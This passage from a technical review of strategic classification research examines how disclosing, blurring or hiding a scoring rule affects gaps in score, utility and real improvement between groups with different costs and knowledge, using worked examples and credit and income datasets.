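| Taiwan-Credit, age | 25 or under; over 25 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Taiwan-Credit, education | College or graduate school; high school | 0.05 | 0.52 |
| Taiwan-Credit, marriage | Married; not married | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| Adult, age | 35 or under; over 35 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Adult, country | Western countries; all others | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| Adult, education | High school or above; below high school | 0.20 | 0.77 |

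Every group improved, but the gaps ranged from 0.05 to 0.66. In the Taiwan dataset, the two education groups have the highest bound and the smallest gap. The formula above implies that these two groups see rather different parts of w*, but that the parts are about equally long.

The exercise uses real features, but nobody was observed learning a rule or responding to one, and we don't know whether the people in the data learned from others of the same age or education. With identity costs, changing any feature by one unit costs the same, and the simulated people can even change their age or country of origin. The sizes of the gaps depend on these assumed costs, so 0.66 can't be converted into dollars or a chance of repayment.

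The limit of five directions matters most. Thousands of people who share an age bracket still differ in many ways, so a group that could see all its members' features and exact scores could probably work out nearly the whole rule, and the gaps would almost disappear. The choice of directions also depends on units, because a feature recorded in dollars varies far more than one recorded in years unless someone rescales the data first.

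In a further test, the researchers gave the groups different cost matrices, and one of the two age groups in the Taiwan data got worse. They say they drew every entry of these matrices at random between −1 and 1. Taken literally, that almost never produces a positive definite matrix, which the response formula needs to give people's best choice. The test is therefore weak evidence that harm would occur at realistic costs.

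### One friend from outside

People in the model learn only from their own group. Bechavod and colleagues acknowledge that information may cross between groups, and they account for this by enlarging a group's space to include any outsiders its members can see. This works so well that it raises doubt about how long the differences between groups could last.

If the group from the earlier example, whose two features are always equal, meets an outsider with features (1, 0) and a score of 1, its members learn that the first weight is 1. Since the weights add up to 1.5, the second must be 0.5, and the group now knows the whole rule. With more features, each new acquaintance adds one missing direction, provided their features are not a weighted sum of those the group has already seen. A group that sees five directions out of fourteen would need at most nine such acquaintances.

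People could also learn from members of their own group who have already responded. In the harm example, the second group starts with no variation in its second feature, but its first responders end up with less of that feature and lower scores than they expected. Anyone who studied their results could work out the second weight. If the decision-maker then kept the same rule, the next people in the group would raise both features, and their true quality would rise by 0.032a instead of falling. The model rules this out because people learn only from the first members, whose features haven't changed. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) studies a repeated version of the problem, in which people can't see the current rule and respond to what they observed in the past.

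Both shortcuts depend on exact scores. Suppose two members of a group have features (1, 1) and (1, 1.1). Their true scores are 1.5 and 1.55, from which anyone can recover the weights (1, 0.5). If the lender rounds scores to one decimal place, the second score becomes 1.6, and the weights that fit are (0.5, 1), the true weights reversed. With identity costs, people who relied on these weights would gain 1 point, less than the 1.125 they would gain by treating the two features as equally important.

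Noise makes differences between groups more plausible, because people can't learn much about a feature that hardly varies around them. But it also means they no longer infer exactly Πw. Bechavod and colleagues motivate the model with lenders' decisions on friends' loan applications. People would learn even less from these, since an approval or denial shows only whether the friend's score reached the cutoff.

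The model also assumes that people know the score has no constant term. With that knowledge, they can learn the weight of a feature even when it has the same nonzero value for everyone in their group. Without it, they could learn only from differences between members, so they could learn nothing about that feature's weight.

### Would people guess so cautiously?

In directions where their peers' scores give no information about the rule, people in the model act as if the rule gave no reward. Bechavod and colleagues justify this as caution, since changing in an unknown direction takes effort and may achieve nothing. That is reasonable if a person can work on what they understand without affecting the rest. It fails when changes are linked, as in the harm example, where people who thought they were being cautious ended up worse off. Decomposable costs exclude such cases.

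The cautious guess also depends on the units people use to measure their features, and caution gives no reason to prefer one unit over another. Suppose the group with equal features records the second one in units a tenth of the size, such as millimetres instead of centimetres. The smallest rule that fits is now (0.0149, 0.1485), or (0.0149, 1.485) in the old units. It gives almost all the credit to the second feature, although the people, their scores and the real rule are the same. If their costs are also unchanged, they now gain 0.757 points at a cost of 1.103, whereas before they gained 1.125 at a cost of 0.563.

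People usually also have other clues. A borrower whose relatives all pay on time has never seen what a missed payment does to a score, but may know from FICO's published weights that payment history counts the most. Avasarala and colleagues therefore let people combine prior beliefs with an imprecise view of the rule.

Other researchers doubt that people try to infer a rule at all. In *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (2026), people imitate those nearby who were accepted. Blum, Naggita and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Positive and Negative Role Models to Help People Make Good Decisions*, study people who don't know which of their role models are worth copying. A student who knows two good role models and two bad ones, and can't tell them apart, picks a good one half the time. If a school reveals one of the bad ones, the chance rises to two thirds. If it reveals a good one, the student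 is certain to copy that person. But a student who knows no good role models gains nothing from learning which ones are bad.

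## How much of the rule to reveal

A decision-maker can also tell everyone about its rule, but vaguely. Avasarala and colleagues model vagueness as random error. In their model, each person sees

S = w + σZ,

where Z is a list of independent draws from a standard normal distribution, one per feature. The number σ sets the size of the errors, in the same units as the weights. At σ = 0 people see the rule itself. At σ = 1, with the running example's weights of 1 and 0.5, a typical error is as large as the bigger weight. Both groups get equally accurate signals, and the decision-maker chooses σ.

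### Taking the signal at face value

Some people treat the signal as the rule, so S takes the place of w in their best response:

Δx = A⁻¹S = A⁻¹w + σA⁻¹Z.

The errors in Z average zero, so the average change is A⁻¹w, the same as under full disclosure. The average gains in score are still 0.75 and 0.333, and the expected score gap stays at 0.417 however vague the signal is.

The average feature change doesn't depend on σ, but individual changes spread out as σ grows, so Avasarala and colleagues' remark that the feature change itself doesn't depend on σ is true only of the average. At σ = 1, if you pick one person at random from each group, there is a 29% chance that the higher-cost person gains more points. Errors cancel out in the group averages only if people make them independently. If a lender published one vague description and everybody misread it in the same way, the gap between the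 group averages would be random. At σ = 1, the gap would have a mean of 0.417 and a standard deviation of 0.417, and the higher-cost group would gain more on average about 16% of the time.

Mistakes lower people's utility even when they leave the average score unchanged. A person whose changes differ from the best response by a list of errors e loses ½eᵀAe in utility. Here e = σA⁻¹Z, so the loss is ½σ²ZᵀA⁻¹Z, which averages ½σ² times the *trace* of A⁻¹ (the sum of its diagonal entries). The trace is 1/2 + 1 = 1.5 for the lower-cost group and 1/4 + 1/3 = 0.583 for the higher-cost group, so the lower-cost group loses 2.6 times as much utility on average from the same noise.

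Suppose two people, one from each group, both believe the score's weights are (0.3, 1.2) when they are actually (1, 0.5). The lower-cost person raises the first feature by 0.15 and the second by 1.2, which adds 0.75 points at a cost of 0.743, a net gain of less than 0.01. The higher-cost person raises them by 0.075 and 0.4, which adds 0.275 points at a cost of 0.251, a net gain of 0.024. Lower costs lead people to make larger changes, and here those changes are based on the wrong weights.

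Subtracting the average losses from the utilities under full disclosure gives a utility gap of 0.208 − 0.458σ².

| Noise σ | Utility, lower-cost group | Utility, higher-cost group | Utility gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.375 | 0.167 | 0.208 |
| 0.5 | 0.188 | 0.094 | 0.094 |
| 0.674 | 0.034 | 0.034 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.375 | −0.125 | −0.250 |

The utility gap closes at σ ≈ 0.67, then reverses and grows without bound as σ increases. By σ = 1, both groups would do better to ignore the signal. Under the paper's printed definition of the utility gap, which omits the ½, the higher-cost group would be ahead at any amount of noise.

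Even when the averages are equal, many people lose out through bad luck. At σ = 0.674, about 32% of lower-cost people and 28% of higher-cost people are worse off than if they had changed nothing. About 23% of people see a negative weight on the second feature, so they lower a feature that counts in their favour.

### Combining the signal with a prior belief

A more careful person, whom Avasarala and colleagues call Bayesian, knows that the signal is noisy and weighs it against what they already believed. Before seeing the signal, a Bayesian person thinks each weight follows a normal distribution with variance γ², centered on their best guess for that weight. The vector ω lists these guesses.

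When a normal prior meets a signal with normal noise, the best new guess is an average of the two, weighted by their precision (one divided by the variance). The prior has precision 1/γ² and the signal 1/σ², so the signal's share of the total is

β = γ² / (γ² + σ²),

and the new guess is ω + β(S − ω). The score is linear in the weights, so the expected score depends only on this guess and not on how sure the person is of it. The response is therefore

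Δx = A⁻¹[ω + β(S − ω)].

Suppose ω = 0 and γ² = 1, so people have no idea whether a feature counts for or against them but expect weights of roughly size 1. At σ = 1, they halve the signal they see before acting on it, so someone who sees (0.3, 1.2) acts on (0.15, 0.6). If this person is in the lower-cost group, their gain after costs is 0.189, compared with 0.008 if they had acted on the full signal.

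With this prior, people shrink every signal towards zero, so noise now reduces the average gain in score. Both groups' gains and the score gap are β times what they would be under full disclosure.

| Noise σ | Score gap | Utility, lower-cost group | Utility, higher-cost group | Utility gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.417 | 0.375 | 0.167 | 0.208 |
| 1 | 0.208 | 0.094 | 0.052 | 0.042 |
| √5 ≈ 2.24 | 0.069 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0 |
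| √11 ≈ 3.32 | 0.035 | 0.003 | 0.004 | −0.002 |

The utility gap falls faster than the score gap because the lower-cost group still loses more from each error. It reaches zero at σ = √5, then drops very slightly below zero, with its minimum at σ = √11. As σ increases further, people hardly respond to the signal, and both groups' utilities approach zero. The paper's general result is that a gap that drops below zero like this crosses zero twice. With a prior mean of zero, however, it crosses only once, because it then approaches zero from below without reaching it.

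To equalize the groups' utilities, a decision-maker would need to know how confident people are in their prior. With a prior variance of 2 instead of 1, the utilities are equal at σ = 0.91. With any prior variance below 0.91, the lower-cost group has higher utility at every level of noise. Most lenders could not estimate the variance of applicants' private beliefs about a credit score to one decimal place.

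### Equality that helps nobody

Avasarala and colleagues suggest that when people take signals at face value, a decision-maker interested in fairness should choose the level of noise that equalizes the two groups' utilities. They acknowledge that both groups do best under full information.

Hiding more of the rule narrows the gap but leaves both groups much worse off. With the Bayesian responses above, going from full disclosure to σ = √5 takes the lower-cost group from 0.375 to 0.010 and the higher-cost group from 0.167 to 0.010. The higher-cost group, whose disadvantage is the reason to object to the gap, loses 94% of what it had. Philosophers discuss such cases under the name *levelling-down objection*. If equality is good in itself, then a change that reduces inequality by making some people worse off and nobody better off is an improvement in at least one respect, and many people find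 that hard to believe.

An egalitarian can answer that equality is one value among several and that the losses here outweigh it. That position is coherent, but it abandons the recommendation. If the decision-maker must weigh the utility gap against people's welfare, they should look at both groups' utilities and not only at the difference between them. Any view that gives priority to the worse-off group clearly favors full disclosure, which gives that group a utility of 0.167 rather than 0.010.

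The gap was objectionable because people of equal quality received different benefits due to circumstances they hadn't chosen. Noise doesn't remove this unfairness either, and it adds another such circumstance, the signal each applicant happens to receive. At σ = √5, a third of applicants think the most important feature counts against them.

The better defence of noise is that the model's utility may be the wrong measure. It gives each point a fixed value, whatever other people score. That suits a borrower whose interest rate falls with each point, but not applicants competing for a fixed number of college places, where only relative scores matter. There, a general drop in scores does no harm in itself, and a smaller score gap helps the higher-cost group.

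Suppose starting scores in both groups follow the same normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Under full disclosure, a random higher-cost applicant beats a random lower-cost one 38% of the time. With Bayesian responses at σ = √5, this rises to 48%, and the higher-cost applicant's average spending falls from 0.167 to 0.045. These figures are only indicative, because people would adjust their effort to the value of an extra point, which in a contest depends on how crowded the scores are. Still, vagueness can clearly leave the higher-cost group better off if the score only ranks people and they discount vague information, so the levelling-down objection doesn't apply in that case.

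This defence fails if people take the signal at face value. At σ = 0.674, the average score gap is still 0.417, so the higher-cost group's chances in a contest barely change, while its average spending rises from 0.167 to 0.299. The two groups have equal utilities only because the lower-cost group wastes even more.

So equal utilities are poor evidence of fairness here. Whether the noise helped the higher-cost group depends on what the score is for and how people interpret vague information, and the utility gap measures neither of these.

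### When disclosure narrows the gap

So far both groups have started with the same beliefs. In the second half of their paper, Avasarala and colleagues let these prior beliefs differ, using the projection Π from Bechavod and colleagues. Each group's best guess before the signal is Π_g w, the part of the rule it can infer from its own members. Their example is a bank whose applicants include salaried employees, who know how lenders treat steady income and tax returns, and gig workers, who know more about irregular earnings and alternative credit scores.

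The score gap is then a weighted average of two numbers, the gap when people have only their prior and the gap when they know the rule:

score gap = (1 − β) wᵀ(A₁⁻¹Π₁ − A₂⁻¹Π₂)w + β wᵀ(A₁⁻¹ − A₂⁻¹)w.

More disclosure raises β and moves the gap towards the second number. If costs are diagonal, and each group either knows a feature's weight or guesses zero, we can work out the effect one feature at a time. Let w be the feature's weight, and let a₁ and a₂ be the feature's cost coefficients in the lower-cost and higher-cost groups.

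| Who already knows the feature's weight | Effect of full disclosure on the score gap |
|---|---|
| Both groups | None |
| Neither group | Raises it by w²(1/a₁ − 1/a₂) |
| Only the higher-cost group | Raises it by w²/a₁ |
| Only the lower-cost group | Lowers it by w²/a₂ |

Disclosure therefore narrows the gap only through features whose weights the lower-cost group knows and the higher-cost group doesn't. Suppose the lower-cost group in the running example knows the whole rule, perhaps from paid advisers, and the higher-cost group knows only the second weight. Without disclosure, the groups gain 0.75 and 0.083 points, a gap of 0.667. Full disclosure raises the higher-cost group's gain to 0.333 and cuts the gap to 0.417. If neither group knew anything, full disclosure would instead raise the gap from zero to 0.417, because both groups would learn the rule but the lower-cost group could act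 on it at lower cost.

The paper proves that more disclosure can narrow the gap under every possible rule only if the lower-cost group knows everything the higher-cost group knows about the rule. The table implies a stricter condition, that the lower-cost group must already know the whole rule, because revealing any feature that neither group knew about adds to the gap. Under a particular rule, disclosure can still narrow the gap if the features known only to the lower-cost group matter enough.

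When disclosing the rule helps, a vague hint is a poor substitute. The next table uses a prior variance of 1 and continues the example in which only the lower-cost group knows the whole rule.

| Signal | Utility, lower-cost group | Utility, higher-cost group | Utility gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.375 | 0.042 | 0.333 |
| Noisy (σ = 0.80) | 0.196 | 0.078 | 0.118 |
| Exact | 0.375 | 0.167 | 0.208 |

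The noisy signal gives the smallest utility gap, but most of the reduction comes from misleading the lower-cost group. Its members' initial beliefs were correct but uncertain, so a noisy signal moves their beliefs away from the true rule. The higher-cost group gains from the signal, but less than a third of what it would gain from the exact rule.

Shared misconceptions also affect the score gap. If everyone starts out believing the weights are (0.5, 2), they overrate the second feature, where the lower-cost group has its greatest relative advantage. The score gap is then 0.792 without a signal, and disclosure reduces it to 0.417. Noise can eliminate the gap only if people's prior beliefs are so wrong that acting on them alone would put the lower-cost group behind, and a regulator could hardly aim for that.

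When the groups have the same costs, any gap comes only from differences in what they knew beforehand, and full disclosure removes it. The paper says the score gap is at most (1 − β) · ‖A‖⁻¹ · ‖w‖ · r, where r is the overlap measure of Bechavod and colleagues and ‖A‖ is the most A can stretch a vector. The limit should use ‖A⁻¹‖ instead of ‖A‖⁻¹. For example, take A = diag(1, 100) and w = (1, 1), with one group knowing only the first weight and the other only the second. Without a signal, the groups gain 1 and 0.01 points, so the gap is 0.99. This exceeds the printed limit of 0.02 but is within the corrected limit of 2. The limit on the utility gap has the same error.

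The version published in conference proceedings in October 2025 still contains this error, along with the missing ½ and the remark that noise doesn't affect face-value responses. None of the three changes the paper's main conclusions.

### Does secrecy serve the decision-maker?

Decision-makers usually keep rules secret to stop people from gaming them. Whether this works is a separate question from how it affects the gap between groups. If a known pass mark would reject someone even after their best response, every change that would let them pass must take more effort or money than acceptance is worth to them. People who are unsure of the rule still won't spend more than acceptance is worth, so they won't pass by accident either. If the rule stays the same, secrecy can therefore turn acceptances into rejections but never the reverse. It improves accuracy only if most of the people it newly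 rejects are unqualified.

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies a firm that designs its rule as if applicants will know it, then keeps it secret. Applicants estimate the rule from other people's features and results. The *price of opacity* is the firm's error rate under secrecy minus its error rate under disclosure.

Even a small error in people's estimates of the rule can lead to many wrong rejections. Suppose the college with only lower-cost applicants sets its mark at 6.22, so that applicants find it worth the effort to pass only if they start at 5 or above. If they believe the mark is 6.12, qualified applicants who start below 6.12 raise their scores to exactly 6.12 and fail, and those who start between 6.12 and 6.22 do nothing and also fail. An error of a tenth of a point therefore leads the college to reject every qualified applicant who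 started below 6.22. If applicants instead believe the mark is 6.32, only those who start between 5 and 5.10 give up, though some others raise their scores more than they need to.

Ghalme and colleagues prove that keeping the rule secret raises the error rate whenever the share of people whose result changes is more than twice the error rate under disclosure. Each changed result either adds an error or removes one, and secrecy can't remove more errors than occur under disclosure. If more than twice that many results change, secrecy must add more errors than it removes.

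One test of this used 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an American peer-to-peer lending site, with six features such as available credit and the number of credit inquiries. When simulated applicants knew the rule, a method designed for strategic applicants was about as accurate (84%) as an ordinary linear rule was when applicants changed nothing. When applicants had to learn the rule from a few examples, the method's error rate was about 9 percentage points higher than when they knew it. With 1,024 examples each, most applicants who changed their features moved in the right direction, but many stopped short of the boundary. Even with 4,096 examples each, far more than any borrower could collect, the error rate was still about 4 points higher.

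Secrecy did the most harm to people who knew few others. When applicants saw only a few other people's results, the firm rejected roughly half of the qualified applicants it would have approved if it had disclosed its rule. The site once had a social network, so the researchers could also simulate what individual users would infer from their friends and friends of friends. One user qualified for a loan without changing anything, but nearly all of that user's contacts had been turned down. In the simulation, the user inferred the wrong rule from their results, changed features and lost the loan. Because these responses are simulated and the labels are Prosper's own credit grades rather than repayment records, the experiment shows how errors could spread but doesn't measure how often they do.

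The comparison is also somewhat biased against secrecy, because the firm sets a demanding rule expecting people to know it and then doesn't tell them. Ghalme and colleagues show that a firm that could predict how people would misread its rule could design the rule accordingly. They also construct a population for which the price of opacity is negative, meaning that the firm does better by keeping its rule secret.

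Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, study when a decision-maker gains by telling people only part of the truth. Applicants share a prior belief about which rule is in use. The decision-maker announces a set of possible rules that must include the real one, much as a technology firm might tell candidates that an interview will cover lists and binary trees.

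In one example, half the applicants start at 0 and half at 0.4, and only those at 0.4 are qualified. Acceptance adds 1 to an applicant's utility, and each unit of change subtracts 1. The real cutoff is 0.5, but applicants assign a 20% probability to 0.1, 10% to 0.5 and 70% to 0.7.

| What the decision-maker announces | Applicants who start at 0 | Applicants who start at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| The mark is 0.5 | Move to 0.5 and pass | Move to 0.5 and pass |
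| Nothing | Move to 0.7 and pass | Move to 0.7 and pass |
| The mark is 0.1 or 0.5 | Move to 0.1 and fail | Move to 0.5 and pass |

After the partial announcement, people think 0.1 is twice as likely as 0.5. Those who start at 0 prefer a two-thirds chance of acceptance at a cost of 0.1 to certain acceptance at a cost of 0.5. The qualified applicants need to move only 0.1 to be certain of acceptance, so they do. The decision-maker has said only true things and now classifies everyone correctly.

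In another example, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2, applicants are qualified from 1.9 upwards, and the mark is 2. If people know the mark, everyone above 1 moves to 2 and accuracy is 55%. If people instead think there is a 90% chance that the mark is 1.8, accuracy is 100%, but everyone who starts between 0.9 and 1.8, which is 45% of all applicants, makes the effort to reach 1.8 and fails. The decision-maker can get this result without saying anything, because the announcement that achieves it only repeats what people already believe.

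Both examples depend on people's beliefs happening to suit the decision-maker. The second also depends on the scale stopping at 2. If the college could set a mark of 2.9, full disclosure would work perfectly, because people would find a shortfall of up to one unit worth closing. Even when the decision-maker knows exactly what people believe, finding the best announcement is computationally intractable in general, though Cohen and colleagues give an efficient method for the case where people think all the possible marks are equally likely.

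Their most general result is that, for a fixed mark at or above the true standard, full disclosure minimizes wrongful rejections whatever people believe, while silence produces no more wrongful acceptances than full disclosure does. A lender that fears defaults much more than lost customers therefore has a reason to keep the rule secret, and a university that mainly wants to avoid turning away good students has a reason to publish it.

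People may also respond to uncertainty by preparing for the worst. Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, assume that applicants change their features only if they would then pass under every rule the decision-maker has said it might use. For example, a firm could announce that its interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms, without saying which. Candidates who are strong in one area have to prepare for the other as well, and those who are weak in both may decide that preparing isn't worthwhile. For a given rule, announcing more possible rules alongside it can only increase the social burden, because qualified people have to satisfy more conditions to be sure of passing. But a decision-maker that can rely on ambiguity to deter gaming may choose a less demanding rule, and the burden can then be lower than under full disclosure.

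## When the change is real improvement

Changing a person's features by Δx adds w·Δx to their score and w*·Δx to their true quality, and these amounts can be very different. Suppose that in the running example only the first feature contributes to true quality, so w* = (1, 0). The test result might reflect what a student has learned, while the coursework record reflects only how well they present their work. Each group's gain in score then splits into real improvement and gaming.

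| | Lower-cost group | Higher-cost group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in score | 0.75 | 0.333 | 0.417 |
| Real improvement | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gaming | 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.167 |

Real improvement accounts for 60% of the score gap. The gap divides cleanly into real and unreal parts only because the score gives the test its true weight. If w* were (2, 0), the groups would differ by 0.5 in true quality, which is more than they differ in score.

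Gaming makes the lower-cost group look 0.167 points better than it is relative to the other group. The college can fix this by dropping coursework from the score. The remaining gap of 0.25 is accurate, because students in the lower-cost group now know more as a result of their lower cost of learning. This is a gap in opportunity, and correcting the score doesn't remove it. If the college added 0.25 points to every higher-cost student's score, those students would still know less, on average, than classmates with the same score. The gap would close only if the groups' costs changed or the college stopped rewarding anyone for learning.

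It is less clear who is to blame for this gap. The college didn't set the price of tutoring, but it chose a rule under which students who face a higher price learn less. Without the rule, though, neither group would have learned anything extra, so the higher-cost students did improve, just by less than the other group.

### When one change causes another

So far, changing one feature has not affected the others. In *Causal Strategic Linear Regression*, Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020) give the example of a driver who buys a new car, which can raise both the car's safety rating and the amount an insurer would have to pay if it were damaged.

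Efthymiou, Fedorova and Podimata (2025), in *Desirable Effort Fairness and Optimality Trade-offs in Strategic Learning*, represent such effects with a *contribution matrix*, C. Row i of C lists how much a unit of effort on each feature adds to feature i. A person who makes efforts e changes their features by Ce and pays ½eᵀAe. They believe the rule is Πw, so the entries of CᵀΠw are the points that a unit of each effort seems to bring, counting every feature it affects. Putting these points in place of the weights in the earlier formula gives the best response:

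e = A⁻¹CᵀΠw.

(The printed definition of C has its rows and columns the other way round from this formula. It also adds the weights along a chain of causes, where a linear model would multiply them.)

Suppose everyone knows the rule, and each unit of effort on coursework also adds half a unit to the test result. Each unit of that effort now adds 0.5 points directly and 0.5 through the test.

| | Lower-cost group | Higher-cost group | Gap |
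|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | (0.5, 1) | (0.25, 0.333) | |
| Change in features | (1, 1) | (0.417, 0.333) | |
| Gain in score | 1.5 | 0.583 | 0.917 |
| Real improvement | 1 | 0.417 | 0.583 |

Working on coursework raises true quality, although the better record itself still adds nothing. The gap in real improvement between the groups more than doubles because the higher-cost group's relative disadvantage is greatest in coursework.

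A decision-maker can't tell from the changes alone whether one feature caused the other. The lower-cost group would make the same changes at the same cost if there were no causal link and the cost matrix had 2 and 1.5 on the diagonal and −1 off it. Miller and colleagues use linked costs of this kind to show that even a rule that uses only a non-causal feature can produce improvement. If the cost matrix has 2 for the causal feature, 1 for the other and −1 off the diagonal, people scored only on the non-causal feature raise it by two units and the causal feature by one, because raising both costs less than raising the non-causal feature alone. So a decision-maker can't tell whether a rule encourages gaming just by checking which features it uses.

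### What a decision-maker needs to know

Kleinberg and Raghavan ask when a teacher can get students to put all their effort into studying. In their model, each student divides a fixed amount of effort among studying, cheating on the test and copying homework answers. Suppose an hour of studying adds two points to both the test and the homework, an hour of cheating adds three to the test, and an hour of copying adds three to the homework. If only the test counts, students will cheat. If both count equally, an hour of studying adds four points in total, compared with three for cheating or copying. With these numbers, no option beats studying as long as neither weight is more than twice the other.

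Whether a rule can get students to study depends on how quickly they could earn the same marks in other ways. Matching an hour of studying would take 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in total, so students have no reason to switch. If cheating and copying each added five points an hour, 24 minutes of each would be enough, and no rule that rewards higher marks could get students to study at all. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if some rule under which higher marks never hurt can produce a given division of effort, a linear rule can too.

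This result assumes that every hour of effort has the same cost. Under quadratic costs, the first minutes of cheating have almost no cost, so everyone cheats a little. With equal weights and the same cost coefficient for all three activities, students would put in four units of studying for every three of cheating and three of copying.

The teacher in this model knows what each activity achieves. Miller and colleagues prove that a decision-maker needs such causal knowledge to induce improvement. Suppose a procedure could always find a rule that induces improvement, or report that none exists. If people could change only one feature, the procedure would find a rule exactly when that feature affects true quality. Repeating this for each feature would reveal the causes of true quality, which are hard to learn from data that show only correlations. Intuition is a poor substitute for causal knowledge.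 Miller and colleagues cite evidence that rewarding employees for punctuality doesn't raise productivity, though it sounds as if it should.

Shavit and colleagues address this difficulty by letting the decision-maker experiment. An insurer may not know whether driving courses make people safer or merely attract safe drivers, but it can offer some customers a discount for taking one and see whether they have fewer accidents. The decision-maker gives each part of the population a rule that rewards a single feature, then compares average outcomes. With quadratic costs, people's responses are proportional to the weights, so the decision-maker can use the results for single features to predict the result for any mixture. To produce the most improvement, the rule should weight each feature by the improvement it produced alone.

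The next table applies this to the running example with the link from coursework to the test, limiting the sum of the squared weights to 1.

| Rule | Improvement, lower-cost group | Improvement, higher-cost group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test only: (1, 0) | 0.75 | 0.333 | 0.417 |
| Coursework only: (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| Greatest total: (0.852, 0.524) | 0.901 | 0.371 | 0.530 |

The first rule predicts true quality exactly. The third produces more improvement but overrates people with good coursework. Shavit and colleagues show more generally that accurate prediction, improvement and learning the true weights can require different rules. Both groups do better under the rule with the greatest total improvement, unlike in Bechavod and colleagues' example of harm, but the gap between them also grows by about a quarter.

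The method works even if some causes of the outcome are hidden from the decision-maker. An ordinary statistical model would reward a visible feature that is correlated with a hidden cause, and the correlation would break once people changed only the visible feature. However, experiments take time, and some people will spend effort on features that turn out to be useless. Horowitz and Rosenfeld also point out that methods of this kind apply to continuous scores, not to accept-or-reject decisions.

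### Limiting the difference in effort

Efthymiou and colleagues ask what a decision-maker gives up if it must encourage both groups to a similar extent. An outside party, such as a regulator, scores how desirable each feature is. This score is separate from whether changing the feature really improves the outcome. For example, a misleading title may make a video more popular, but advertisers may not want the video platform to reward it.

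The outside party also chooses how to measure the difference between the groups' desirable effort. One option is to multiply the size of the difference for each feature by that feature's desirability and add up the results. The decision-maker caps this total, then picks the rule that meets the cap and either is closest to w* or produces the most true quality across both groups. The cap applies to effort, unlike fairness constraints on who gets accepted.

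In a version of the running example without the causal link, only the first feature is desirable. The groups' efforts on it differ by a quarter of its weight, so capping that difference at 0.1 limits the weight to 0.4. With w* = (1, 0), the closest permitted rule is (0.4, 0). Using this rule instead of w* lowers the lower-cost group's improvement from 0.5 to 0.2 and the higher-cost group's from 0.25 to 0.1. The cap reduces the gap by 60%, but it also reduces the improvement of the higher-cost group, which it is meant to help, by 60%.

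This is levelling down again, which is hard to avoid when one group has higher costs for changing every feature. If everyone knows the rule and features aren't linked, a decision-maker can meet a tighter cap only by putting less weight on desirable features whose costs differ between the groups. The cap makes more sense when the groups differ in what they know. In the earlier example with three features, the decision-maker can move weight to the feature that both groups know about and so encourage both equally.

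Efthymiou and colleagues measure lost accuracy by the squared distance between the rule and w*, which is 0.36 in the example above. They treat this as equivalent to the average squared error in predictions, but that error also depends on how people's features vary. The 0.36 therefore measures how much the cap distorts the rule and is not a rate of wrong decisions.

Their most general bound on the loss, for permitted rules that form a convex set, is 4 when w* has a length of at most 1. This is very loose, because a rule whose weights are all zero always satisfies a cap like the one above and loses at most 1. A sharper bound takes the amount by which w* exceeds the cap, multiplies it by a constant that depends on the shape of the permitted set, and squares the result. This bound shrinks as the cap loosens, so a decision-maker could use it to choose a cap in advance.

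The sharper bound fails when w* is longer than the permitted maximum of 1. For example, with one feature, w* = 2, and a cap of 0.5 on the weight, the loss is 1.5² − 1² = 1.25, but the formula gives 0.25. This does not affect the experiments below, which scale w* to fit within the maximum.

### A one-sided limit

A regulator might object to a gap in encouragement only when it favors the privileged group. This requirement is milder than equal encouragement for both groups, but it makes the best rule harder to find.

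The money-rich and time-rich groups from earlier have cost matrices diag(1, 4) and diag(4, 1). In this example, both features are equally desirable, the money-rich group is privileged, and its total squared effort may exceed the time-rich group's by at most 0.06.

| Rule | Money-rich group's squared effort minus the other group's | Permitted |
|---|---|---|
| (0.25, 0) | 0.059 | Yes |
| (0.64, 0.6) | 0.047 | Yes |
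| Halfway between: (0.445, 0.3) | 0.101 | No |

A set of rules is *convex* when every mixture of two permitted rules is also permitted. A computer can then find the best rule by making small improvements until no more are possible. Here the set isn't convex, so the search can get stuck at a rule that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Efthymiou and colleagues call the problem computationally intractable, but they prove only that it isn't convex. Their conclusion may be too pessimistic, because efficient methods exist for some non-convex problems with a few quadratic constraints.

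A stricter proposed condition is easy to compute. It requires the privileged group's squared effort to be below the cap, whatever the other group does. Any rule that meets this condition also satisfies the original limit. However, the condition can reject rules that give both groups strong and nearly equal encouragement. For example, the rule (0.64, 0.6) produces squared efforts of 0.43 and 0.39, but it fails because 0.43 is far above the cap of 0.06.

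### Tests on income and credit data

Efthymiou and colleagues computed the best capped rules for two datasets that Bechavod and colleagues had also used. For the Adult income data, they linked eight features in a causal graph from earlier research and drew the link strengths at random. They fitted w* to the data and treated education, occupation and class of employment as the desirable features. Each group could again see the rule along five directions. Costs were either equal across groups or twice as high for one group, and a further test used random cost matrices.

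Efthymiou and colleagues used the same divisions by age, country and education as the earlier simulations. With equal costs, the cap reduced accuracy most for the education groups, and this loss took the longest to disappear as the cap loosened. When one group had double costs, the tightest caps greatly reduced accuracy for all three divisions, but accuracy recovered much sooner for the age and country groups. They conclude that equal encouragement reduces accuracy most when the groups differ in the features that the outside party wants people to improve. Total true quality was much less sensitive to differences in information.

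The Taiwan credit data had six features, of which payment history, bill payments and education were the desirable ones. The losses disappeared quickly whether clients were divided by age, education or marriage. On a scale where 1 means two groups had identical views of the rule, the overlap was 0.93 for younger and older clients and about 0.80 for the education and marriage groups.

These overlaps are less informative than they look, because each group missed only one of the six directions. An overlap of 0.80, the lowest possible here, means that the two missing directions were at right angles. With equal costs, the cap could restrict the rule in at most two of the six directions, which probably explains much of the quick recovery. In the Adult data, each group missed three of the eight directions, so the cap could restrict the rule in more of them.

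In the Taiwan test, the sharper theoretical bound on accuracy loss followed the actual losses fairly closely as the cap loosened, while several bounds on lost true quality hardly changed. In both datasets, people's responses were calculated from the formula, so the results show how the cap interacts with real patterns of features but not how real people would respond.

### Pass marks when people really improve

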